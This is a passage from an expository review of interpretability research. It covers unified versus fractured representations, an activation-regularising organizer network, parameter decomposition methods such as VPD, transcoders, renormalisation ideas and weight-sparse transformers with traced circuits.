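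The networks also differ in how many connections they use. The evolved skull is a small, sparse network embedded in a larger architecture, and it leaves most of the possible connections unused. Gradient descent started with random values on all of them. Some of the disorder may come from the density of the trained network and not from gradient descent itself. Kumar and colleagues allow for this by attributing the disorder only to "conventional" training, on a fixed architecture with one fixed target, and they suggest that pruning or a suitable penalty might help.

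There is also evidence that NEAT alone does not explain the internal order. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as explicit targets and no people choosing. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Size is an indirect sign of fracture, but the result suggests that how the search proceeded mattered more than the algorithm. Kumar and colleagues stress the order of discovery, because a network that finds symmetry first can build on it, whereas one that learns the two sides separately has to reconcile them later.

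### The objection about the basis

The trained network might be orderly in a different basis, with neurons that look chaotic only because each one mixes several clean features. Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and displayed the activations along those directions instead of neuron by neuron. The patterns looked slightly more organised, but still far less organised than the evolved network's.

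Principal components are only one of infinitely many sets of directions, so the researchers also swept weights in random directions. They picked a random column of a random layer's weight matrix and changed all its entries together, in random proportions. This is equivalent to rotating the matrix at random and then sweeping a single weight. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways and stayed symmetric, while the trained network's skull still became distorted.

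This reply works well for symmetry. Any weighted sum of mirror-symmetric patterns is itself mirror-symmetric. If all of a layer's features were symmetric in some rotated basis, every neuron would be a weighted sum of those features and so would be symmetric too. The trained network's neurons are not symmetric, so a rotation could at most confine the asymmetry to a few directions.

The reply is weaker for separate parts such as the mouth and the eyes. A random direction mixes many features, so it would almost never line up with a "mouth" direction even if the trained network had one. Saha and colleagues found hidden modules in their tanh networks by using data from each task to search for the right directions. A similar search, using pictures with different mouths, could still find a mouth direction in the trained skull network.

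### From a skull to a language model

Even if the contrast is as sharp as it looks, it comes from networks that each learned one picture. The network trained on the skull was trained on every pixel, so there were no unseen cases on which a symmetric solution could have done better. A language model's training data contains the same regularity in many forms, such as adding apples, prices and votes, and one shared method may be the most efficient way to cover them all. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a single network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, and leave this to future work. That experiment would be a far better test of whether the contrast extends to large models than more examples from Picbreeder.

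Their behavioural evidence is weak. They asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered correctly in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly answered 10 in all three. They conclude that the model used different procedures for stationery and for animals. But a model with a single adding procedure would also get the total wrong if it misread one of the numbers in the animal question, and repeating each question three times cannot show which explanation is right.

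GPT-4 does not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have learned one general procedure, or only enough separate ones to cover the common cases. They are right that correct answers can't settle this, but then errors count in favour of the hypothesis and correct answers never count against it. Their examples from GPT-4o, which they tested in 2025, have similar problems. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. In one answer it replaced "I" with "You" and also changed "am" to "are", which it was supposed to leave alone. Kumar and colleagues count this as entanglement between grammar and following instructions. The tasks were also not equivalent, because a list of numbers has no grammar to preserve.

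Studies that look at a model's computations are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite one that found Anthropic's model Claude adding 36 and 59 partly by a rule of thumb about the approximate size of the numbers. Another study examined a small transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The transformer tracked the state of the board with many narrow rules that applied only to particular squares, whereas a person would use one rule for the whole board.

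A follow-up paper, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), gives evidence on both sides. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who co-wrote the skull paper, also worked on this one. The new paper notes that researchers have found smooth, regular structures in language models for counting, colours and the days of the week. It also cites a study in which GPT-5's score for following instructions fell by 18.3% when a prompt's wording changed but its meaning did not. It suggests that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones elsewhere. That would fit the evidence so far, but nobody yet has a good measure of FER to test it with.

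### When training finds a unified solution

*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) helps to explain why both kinds of evidence exist. It argues on philosophical grounds that training produces patchwork solutions by default. Large networks can fit their data in many ways, even memorising random labels, and many of these ways are patchworks. Gradient descent tends to reach a patchwork first because it can correct errors on one kind of input without finding what that kind has in common with others. Once every training answer is right, reorganising the network does little to reduce the loss.

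Under Freeborn's conditionality thesis, a network generally reaches a unified solution only when something counteracts these tendencies. Two conditions seem especially important: a steady pressure towards simpler solutions, and a simple regularity in the subject that the architecture can represent. Freeborn does not discuss the skull, but it fits the thesis, because the picture has an obvious regularity and the training did not push the network to find it. The thesis also implies that making a network larger will not by itself produce a unified solution.

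Freeborn's main example is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 12, 10 + 5 = 3. When researchers train a small transformer on some of the possible sums, it soon gets all of those right but does no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the rest climbs quickly to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

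In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what one of these networks had learned. The network turned each number into a rotation and added two numbers by combining their rotations, as turning a clock hand twice adds hours. This one method covered every sum, including those the network had previously memorised. The regular structure had been forming gradually before the accuracy suddenly rose.

Language models, by contrast, seem to do arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules. Freeborn argues that because arithmetic is a minor part of predicting text, there is no particular pressure to simplify it. This explanation is reasonable, but the two cases also differ in many other ways, including model size and how the models receive numbers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

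In the modular case, weight decay, a penalty that pulls all the weights towards zero during training, helps a network reach a unified solution sooner but is not necessary for it. Freeborn says that the pressure came from weight decay, but goes too far in saying that without it the network would go on memorising indefinitely. Sheppard and colleagues trained eight transformers on modular division without weight decay or any other added pressure, and all eight eventually generalised. They took a median of 1,255,000 steps, about 13 times as many as the 98,000 with weight decay.

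### Training a second network to reward regular patterns

Breeding networks by hand would be impractical for a large model, so Sheppard and colleagues looked for a way to get similar order from gradient descent. Their unified factored organizer (UFO) is a second network that monitors the main network's activations during training and penalizes irregular ones.

The organizer is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. In one of the butterfly experiments, its input is a single hidden neuron's activations at all 65,536 pixels, along with a label for the neuron's layer and type of function. The middle layer has only two units, and two numbers can't describe 65,536 unrelated values. The autoencoder can therefore reproduce a neuron's pattern well only if the pattern belongs to a small family that it has learned. A regular pattern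 that resembles others in the network is much more likely to belong to that family than an arbitrary patchwork is.

Each training step then has two updates. For the first, the researchers hold the autoencoder fixed and change the main network's weights to reduce a combined loss:

L = L_task + λ · L_aux

L_task is the error in the picture, L_aux is the autoencoder's average squared error in reproducing the activations, and λ sets the weight of L_aux. A neuron whose activation pattern is hard to reproduce raises the loss, so gradient descent pushes the neuron towards a more regular pattern. The researchers first rescale each neuron's activations to an average of zero and a variance of one, because the main network could otherwise reduce L_aux by making all its activations tiny.

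A large λ at the start could stop the main network from learning the picture at all, so λ has a warm-up. In this experiment, it stays at zero for the first 1,000 steps, rises steadily to 0.1 by step 5,000, and then stays there.

For the second update, the researchers hold the main network fixed and train the autoencoder only on the activations it already reproduces best. If they trained it on everything, the most irregular activations would produce the largest errors and dominate the update. The autoencoder would then learn to reproduce these activations, and the main network would no longer have to change them. In the butterfly experiment, the autoencoder trains on the quarter of each neuron's pixels that it reproduces best.

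Another version of the organizer receives a whole layer's activations for one input, instead of one neuron's activations for all inputs. Sheppard and colleagues also applied both versions to attention weights, which determine how much information one token position takes from another.

### What the organizer did to the butterfly

Ordinary training on the butterfly again produced irregular, asymmetric patterns. With an organizer, more neurons were symmetric, and some showed recognisable features of the butterfly. These networks drew its small body slightly less accurately, apparently in exchange for more regular activations. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the published networks are successful examples.

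This shows that gradient descent can produce more regular patterns without a Picbreeder-like search, but it is less clear that the patterns amount to a UFR. A unified representation should hold each concept once, but the organizer that processed one neuron at a time produced many redundant neurons. It did so because near-copies of a regular pattern are easy for an autoencoder to reproduce, and the loss does not penalise duplicates.

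An organizer rewards compressible activations, but it does not reward keeping the mouth separate from the eyes. Kumar and colleagues warned that UFR is not the same as compression, because the most compressed description of a skull might have no separate control for its jaw. Weight sweeps on the new butterfly networks would test whether their features can vary independently more directly than inspecting their neurons would.

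### What it did to modular division

In the second experiment, Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where x / y is the number z for which y × z leaves the remainder x when divided by 97. For example, 5 / 3 = 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which is 97 + 5. The researchers trained the transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the other half every 1,000 steps. They counted it as having generalised when it reached 99% on the unseen problems. The table gives the median number of steps to generalise over eight runs with different random starts, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

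| What the organizer reproduced | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no organizer) | 98,000 (8 of 8) | 1,255,000 (8 of 8) |
| One attention connection, across problems | 8,000 (8 of 8) | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| A layer's attention weights, for one problem | 13,000 (8 of 8) | 16,000 (8 of 8) |
| One feedforward neuron, across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | no median (1 of 8) |
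| A layer's feedforward neurons, for one problem | 31,000 (8 of 8) | 66,000 (8 of 8) |

The fastest organizer reduced the number of steps needed to generalise about 12-fold with weight decay and 114-fold without it. The second reduction is larger because the baseline was slower without weight decay, and the transformer with both an organizer and weight decay was the fastest of all. Without weight decay, two of the fastest organizer's eight runs also failed to generalise within the limit of 4 million steps. The organizer that received a whole layer's attention weights was nearly as fast and generalised in every run.

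Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether the selective update mattered. For the organizer that reproduced a layer's attention weights, training the autoencoder on all activations raised the median time to generalise with weight decay from 13,000 to 41,000 steps. Leaving the autoencoder untrained, with random weights, gave a median of 33,000. So even an arbitrary bottleneck made the transformer generalise about three times as fast as weight decay alone, perhaps because it forced activations to vary between problems in only a few shared ways. The selective training accounts for the rest of the gain. An untrained autoencoder could also do harm. When it had to reproduce single attention connections, only one run in eight generalised within 150,000 steps.

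These results support Freeborn's claim that pressure towards simpler solutions favours unification, and they show that the pressure can act on activations as well as weights. They provide less evidence that the organizer leads to better solutions, because the transformers without one also passed 99% in the end. The experiment therefore measures how soon a network generalises. The domain was also favourable because every problem had an exact rule, which is the other condition in Freeborn's thesis.

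The speed-ups are measured in the transformer's training steps, not computing time. Each step also requires running the autoencoder, passing gradients back through it and updating it, and Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge this added computation. It is greatest for the versions that follow one neuron or connection across all inputs. With 128 hidden units on each side of its bottleneck, the autoencoder for the butterfly needs about 17 million weights to connect to the 65,536 pixels.

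Those versions also need a fixed slot for every possible input, so they cannot handle an open-ended domain such as text. The versions that process one layer at a time avoid this problem and were more reliable on modular division, but so far they have worked only on fixed-length sequences in which each position always has the same role. The researchers had to find the settings by trial and error, and they have not yet tried an organizer on a language model.

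## Finding separate parts inside a trained dense network

Sheppard and colleagues changed a network's training to make its internal structure more regular. That may be unnecessary if ordinary dense networks already contain separate parts that people miss by looking at one neuron or one layer at a time. Researchers have searched for these parts mainly by splitting a network's activations into features, which is the more common method, or by splitting its weights, which is newer.

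### Splitting the activations

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. Its middle layer is very wide, unlike the narrow one in the organizer's autoencoder, and only a few of the units in that layer can be active at once. Each active unit adds one fixed direction, which ideally represents one feature. In principle, a sparse autoencoder can therefore separate features that the network keeps in superposition.

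A transcoder uses the same design to learn to predict a feedforward layer's output from the layer's input, and can then replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

Neither tool divides up the network's own computation. Activations are the results of that computation, so listing the features before and after a layer doesn't show how the weights turned one set into the other. A transcoder connects the two sets with its own weights, which may produce the same outputs in a different way. An engineer who finds a faulty unit in a transcoder therefore still doesn't know which of the original weights to change.

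The parts also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary splits a "scientist" feature into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. At the extreme, a dictionary with one unit for each training example would reproduce the activations perfectly without revealing any general method.

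### Splitting the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing the weights instead. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and try to describe it more briefly as the sum of several lists, each doing one job. For example, the fact that the sky is blue may be stored in weights across many neurons and layers, but a single list could contain them all. Setting that list to zero should leave the output unchanged when an input has nothing to do with the sky. The approach assumes that a network uses only some of its parts on each input, since a network that always used all of them would have no separate parts to find.

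Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) recovered the known parts of three toy networks, including one with features in superposition and one whose parts spanned several layers. But each component was as large as the whole network, which made the method too computationally demanding for language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD, 2025) replaced these components with much smaller pieces, each confined to one weight matrix. It also learned which pieces are necessary for each input by removing random amounts of the others.

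Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a whole language model, though a small one. Their method is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with V and multiplies U by the result, so V is the input direction the piece responds to and U is the direction of its output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows the pieces to work on features in superposition. Δ is the part of the matrix that the pieces don't account for, and training makes it small.

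The pieces have to meet four requirements:

- Together with Δ, they add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible are necessary on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the unnecessary ones, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

To meet the second and third, VPD trains a separate network that estimates, for each token, how important every piece is. The estimate g runs from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). VPD then multiplies the piece by

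m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 can have any strength from nothing to full, and the output should stay the same throughout.

A rank-one piece is not necessarily simple, because it can do two unrelated jobs on different inputs. VPD therefore gives each piece a penalty proportional to s·log₂(1 + s), where s is the number of tokens on which the piece matters. This penalty grows slightly faster than s, so separating the two jobs reduces the total. For example, the penalty is about 4,480 for one piece that matters on 500 tokens, but about 3,990 in total for two pieces that matter on 250 each, which is 11% lower.

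### A two-piece example

Suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second, so that (1, 0) becomes (2, 0) and (0, 1) becomes (0, 3). One way to split its weights uses these two pieces:

- A reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 0).
- B reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 3).

On the input (1, 0), A outputs (2, 0) and B outputs nothing, so B can go. On (0, 1), A can go.

A different pair, C and D, has the same sum as A and B. C reads (1, 1) and writes (1, 1.5), and D reads (1, −1) and writes (1, −1.5). On (1, 0), C outputs (1, 1.5) and D outputs (1, −1.5), so the layer needs both. If the two inputs rarely occur together, A and B are the better split because one piece is usually enough. But if the inputs always occurred together in equal amounts, C would produce the whole output and D could always be left out. The right parts therefore depend on the data as well as the weights.

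The third requirement rules out a subtler mistake. Suppose a method replaces A with three pieces, where A₁ and A₂ are copies of A and A₃ is −A. The pieces still sum to A. The method labels A₁ as necessary in texts about Paris, A₂ as necessary in texts about Rome, and A₃ as never necessary. The table shows the layer's output for (1, 0) in a text about Paris.

| Pieces kept | Output |
|---|---|
| A₁, A₂ and A₃ | (2, 0) |
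| A₁ | (2, 0) |
| A₁ and A₂ | (4, 0) |
| A₁ and A₃ | (0, 0) |

Keeping all the pieces gives the right answer, and so does removing both unnecessary ones. A method that checked only these two cases would find separate parts for Paris and Rome, although the layer treats the two cities identically. Removing only one of the unnecessary pieces reveals the error.

Thirty removable pieces already allow over a billion combinations, too many to test. SPD tested random ones, but random removals can miss large errors. Suppose a layer has 200 removable pieces, and half add 0.1 to some output while half subtract 0.1. Removing a random fraction of each piece typically changes the output by about 0.4, because most of the effects cancel. Removing only the hundred that subtract changes it by 10. VPD therefore also uses an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the removals step by step to make the output as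 wrong as possible. Without the adversary in training, Bushnaq and colleagues could find removals that made the model's reconstruction worse than random.

An adversary can also be too strict. In a network with superposition, many inactive features each contribute a little interference, so even a correct decomposition can look like the 200 pieces above. In their main evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same removals on every text in a batch so that it can't exploit noise specific to one text. They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a good decomposition should be.

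### The test on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on a large collection of text, then used VPD to decompose the 28 million weights outside its token tables. They allowed VPD up to 38,912 pieces, and it used about 10,000. On average, 205 of those (2.1%) mattered at any one token.

The network that estimates importance is much larger than the model it analyses. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as VPD decomposed.

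The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces in use, leaving out Δ. For each loss, the last column gives the fraction of the original training after which the model performed equally well.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
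| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 matters because late in training even a slight improvement takes a lot of computing. The 205 pieces therefore capture most of what the model learned early on but miss much of what it learned later. This is still a good result by the standards of the field. Bushnaq and colleagues compare it with a sparse autoencoder that recovered about 10% when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4, though they warn that comparisons between such different models are rough.

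The decomposition does worse when an adversary searches for harmful combinations of pieces to remove. The researchers measured the difference between the original and altered predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. Guessing every token with equal probability would score at most 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore ruins the model's predictions, and Shi and colleagues conclude that VPD meets its third requirement only partly.

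### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four feedforward layers at once. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts per matrix, active parts per layer or active weights. But the comparison favoured VPD because it was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained only to match each layer's output.

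When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, the best ones beat VPD under the conditions they had trained for. Some transcoders trained on the original model's activations, without errors from earlier transcoders. One set of these raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But when each transcoder received activations that contained the others' errors, transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 across all conditions. This suggests that transcoders can learn to compensate for particular errors instead of copying what a layer does, and that VPD's pieces are less able to do so because they have to add up to the real weights.

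To test how easy the pieces were to interpret, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activated the same piece and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD matched the ordinary transcoders on this test, but only after the researchers ignored pieces with importance below 0.1.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. The researchers repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many pieces available, and each time about 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. The transcoders used nearly all their units at every size. In a second test, 57% of the features in a small transcoder matched more than one feature in a larger transcoder, compared with 2.7% for VPD's pieces.

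The second test is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD's pieces vary a lot from run to run, and a piece that has no match in another run can't match two pieces there. When the researchers repeated VPD with different random starts, the average similarity between each piece and its closest counterpart was 0.28 (1 means identical). The directions that the pieces read and write were more consistent, at about 0.5. Features from ordinary transcoders scored 0.61 to 0.81.

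This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find the network's true parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest there may be many equally faithful ways to divide the same network. They may be right, but these results don't show whether the different runs found equally good divisions or made different mistakes.

### Jobs that cross attention heads

Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Within a head, the query and key matrices determine how much information one token position takes from each earlier position, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes. Researchers usually study heads one at a time. In this model's second layer, for example, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so a natural name for it is the "previous-token head".

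In VPD's decomposition, by contrast, a single query piece and a single key piece produce much of this behaviour, and both have weights in every head. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended there strongly, while removing other query pieces had no visible effect.

The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and a few common words, and this interaction directs attention to the last boundary in the text. The network therefore uses one query piece in two operations, which sorting heads into types would not reveal.

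Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works with two key pieces, one that responds to "it" and one that responds to "there", "here" and "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is" and "there is", though they sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two key pieces partly duplicate each other, which may be a mild case of the fracture that Kumar and colleagues describe or an artefact of how VPD divided the matrix.

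### Circuits for a pronoun and a bracket

To see how pieces work together across layers, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the ones that produce particular predictions. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers removed as many pieces as they could while still protecting this prediction from an adversary, which left 150 pieces.

The strongest influences follow two paths. One starts at "princess", where pieces in the first layer respond to words about women. Attention in the last layer then carries this information to "lost". Removing the final piece of this path makes the model predict "his". The other path detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. One piece on the first path also responds to scientific text, so the parts are not entirely specialized.

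The researchers then repeated the search without an adversary, requiring only that the pieces they kept be enough to produce the right answer. Six pieces remained, and they predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model. They also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But when an adversary restored harmful combinations of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150 pieces from the earlier search.

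The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out the pieces that suppress rival answers. A researcher could still easily publish the six as the pronoun circuit, because they make a much more appealing explanation than 150. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that many published circuits are probably incomplete in the same way, because the usual methods look for a small, sufficient set of parts and do not use an adversary.

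The circuit for "The prince lost" had 160 pieces. It shared 95 pieces, at the same positions, with the 150-piece princess circuit, including those that respond to "lost". It lacked the pieces that represent femaleness. A six-piece version of the prince circuit predicted "his" even when given the princess sentence, which suggests that the model treats male pronouns as the default.

The second example is a maths expression that begins with an opening angle bracket followed by "u, v". The model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing one of two feedforward pieces reduces this to 0.158, removing the other reduces it to 0.243, and removing both reduces it to 0.046. With both removed, the model favours other symbols, such as a round bracket, so it can still detect that something needs closing but not which symbol should close it.

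This circuit also shows composition, because its second step uses the result of its first. Attention in the second layer brings information about the opening bracket to "v". That information helps activate a query in the third layer, which searches the earlier text for an opening bracket and retrieves more detail about its type.

Both circuits show how strongly one piece affected another on a single prompt, but not the rule that determines the effect on other prompts, so nobody could compute the model's answer from them. To find that rule, researchers would need to work out how pieces combine inside the nonlinear functions of the feedforward layers, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

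### Editing the model by hand

If a piece has one function, changing it should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece in the third layer that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but not to the same character elsewhere. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with the one that makes the model predict "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

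They compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small change to the weights from examples. LoRA trained on 947 examples was better than the hand edit, with fewer side effects. LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby text but more on text in general. The researchers say they picked a favourable case, because the model has a few pieces dedicated to emoticons. The experiment shows that a person can use a piece to predict the effect of an edit, which is useful when there are no training examples. Ordinary training still gives better results when examples are available.

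### Whether the method scales

In *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a forum post announcing the work, the VPD team described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), however, reports that on larger models VPD's pieces are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing. This finding comes from researchers proposing a rival method, but the VPD team has so far published no results on a model larger than the 67-million-weight one. Shi and colleagues note that public dictionaries exist for models up to a thousand times that size.

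The VPD team also acknowledges in the post that the method would have trouble separating many circuits that are all active on every token. VPD tells parts apart by when the network uses them, so two circuits that are always active together look like one.

### Grouping pieces into larger parts

VPD's pieces each lie within one matrix, so a job that spans several layers needs several pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues group them with a rule based on description length, which prefers whichever grouping takes the least information to write down. The cost of a grouping is

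cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α·rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i matters, and rᵢ is the number of pieces it contains. The first term is the cost of naming a group each time it occurs. The second is the cost of describing its contents, and α sets how much that counts. Merging two pieces that usually occur together saves a name, but whenever only one of them is in use, the description includes the other for nothing.

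With 10,000 groups and α = 20, two equally common pieces should merge if each is in use at least 75% of the time that the other is. One of the resulting groups has one piece in the second layer and two in the third, and all three respond mainly to opening angle brackets.

The procedure starts with each piece in its own group and merges groups until one remains, which produces a tree. Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the level of the tree where further merging stops saving information, and they rarely used it because single pieces were easy enough to interpret. They also did not tune α carefully. The rule counts only pieces in use at the same token, so it would miss a job in which one piece acts at an opening bracket and another several tokens later. Because it groups pieces by when they are in use, it also cannot show whether one part is built from the results of another.

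In *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, Watanabe (2018) described a trained network at every level, from single hidden units up to the whole network. He listed each hidden unit's correlations with every input and output, then repeatedly merged the two groups with the most similar lists. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, one of the four largest groups responded to dark pixels in the shape of a 6 and light pixels in the shape of a 7. Its activity correlated positively with the answer "6" and negatively with the answer "7". Other groups were harder to describe, and at a finer level one correlated only weakly with every digit.

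Watanabe acknowledged that the method provides no way to determine which level or way of clustering is best. The method also relies on correlations, which are weaker evidence than ablations. Like the repeated division of stories, this kind of merging produces a tree from almost anything, so the tree is not evidence that the network is hierarchical.

### Borrowing renormalisation from physics

A better method would need a way to decide which details a higher level can safely ignore. Greenspan and colleagues propose borrowing one from renormalisation, a systematic form of coarse-graining used in physics. Each round coarse-grains the description, then rescales it by adjusting the remaining quantities so that the simpler description still gives the right large-scale measurements.

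A standard example is a long row of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, in which neighbours tend to align with strength K. Coarse-graining removes every second magnet by averaging over its two possible directions. The remaining magnets still affect only their nearest neighbours, but with a new strength K′, where

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Rescaling treats the doubled spacing as one unit, so the new row has the same form as the old one and the procedure can repeat. If K starts at 1, it falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. Physicists call a quantity that shrinks in this way "irrelevant" and one that grows "relevant". After enough rounds, only the relevant quantities still affect large-scale behavior.

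Removing detail can also make a description more complicated. On a flat grid of magnets, removing some of them in the same way creates interactions between distant magnets. Greenspan and colleagues use this case to show that a coarse description is useful only if it also has separation of scales. For a neural network, they want a guarantee that, roughly, if the coarse description stays fixed, changing the discarded details can alter a chosen behaviour by at most a small amount ε.

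Suppose an inspector had such a guarantee for fifty coarse features that predict how likely a model is to reveal a password, with ε set to 0.001. The inspector could then ignore everything else in the model, because no combination of the remaining details could raise that probability by more than 0.001. Existing tools set no such limit on the effect of what they leave out. VPD's adversary tests for something similar by searching for harmful combinations, but a failed search does not prove that none exist, as the longer searches showed.

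Greenspan and colleagues present a research programme that aims to provide the guarantee. They plan to start with a toy model of how features combine across scales and then develop a general tool for real networks, but they have not yet produced either. Their precedent is the toy model of superposition, which led to sparse autoencoders.

The analogy with physics also has gaps. Distance is the obvious scale for the magnets, but a network has several candidates, such as the length of a text or the amount of variation along a direction in its activations, and nobody knows which to use or how to combine them. The second step, rescaling, is even less clear, because the authors say that the principles for rescaling a network are currently unknown. They expect rigorous guarantees first in toy models and warn that these may weaken in realistic ones. They also warn of details that physicists call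 "dangerously irrelevant", which shrink with each round of coarse-graining but still have a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. Discarding one would produce a simple description that predicts this behaviour incorrectly.

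## Training networks with few connections

Dividing up a dense network after training is difficult, so some researchers train networks with few connections from the start. Mengistu and colleagues showed in tiny evolved networks that a penalty on connections produces clearer modules and more intermediate results. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied a much stricter limit to language models, training transformers in which nearly every weight is exactly zero. A neuron with few connections has fewer ways to take part in unrelated jobs, and a person tracing its role can follow a few links instead of thousands.

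### Keeping only the largest weights

Each training step begins with an ordinary gradient descent update. The procedure then keeps a fixed share of the weights in each matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contained the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 and the share were half, the procedure would keep 0.9 and −0.6. A weight set to zero can still return because the procedure still computes its gradient. If an update makes its absolute value larger than that of a kept weight, it replaces that weight.

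Training works better when the network starts dense and the limit on nonzero weights tightens gradually. The share of nonzero weights therefore falls steadily over the first half of training until it reaches its target, about 1 in 1,000 for the sparsest models. A milder limit applies to activations, where only the largest quarter stay nonzero at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes.

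The weight limit caps the number of connections but not the number of neurons, so the researchers can widen a network without adding connections, which leaves fewer for each neuron. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes the aim as a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections.

The models learned from Python code that GPT-4 models had written, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Each model kept one dense part, a table of how likely each token is to follow any given token. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store the same information.

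### Isolating the circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. In a third, it must keep track of whether a variable contains a set or a string, because the two need different operations.

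For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit of nodes and edges that could perform it. A node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. Both are much finer units than whole attention heads.

The search gives every node a switch. When a switch is off, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training text. Gradient descent adjusts only the switches, not the model's weights, to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes in use. A switch that is either on or off has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The search aims for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

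Averaged over the tasks, the circuits had about 16 times fewer edges in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Switching off only a task's circuit made the model do much worse on that task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer read the token that opens the string. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the kind of mark.

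Several layers later, one attention head uses both results. Its query is always roughly the same positive number, so its attention depends on the keys of the earlier tokens, which come from the neuron that detects quotation marks. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and skips the text in between. It copies the other neuron's output from that position. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

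A person could write this algorithm in two lines of code, and a separate part of the network carries out each step. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have found the circuit by following edges, without first choosing a task. They also found that some of its nodes, but not all, keep the same meaning throughout the training text.

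### A circuit that counts brackets

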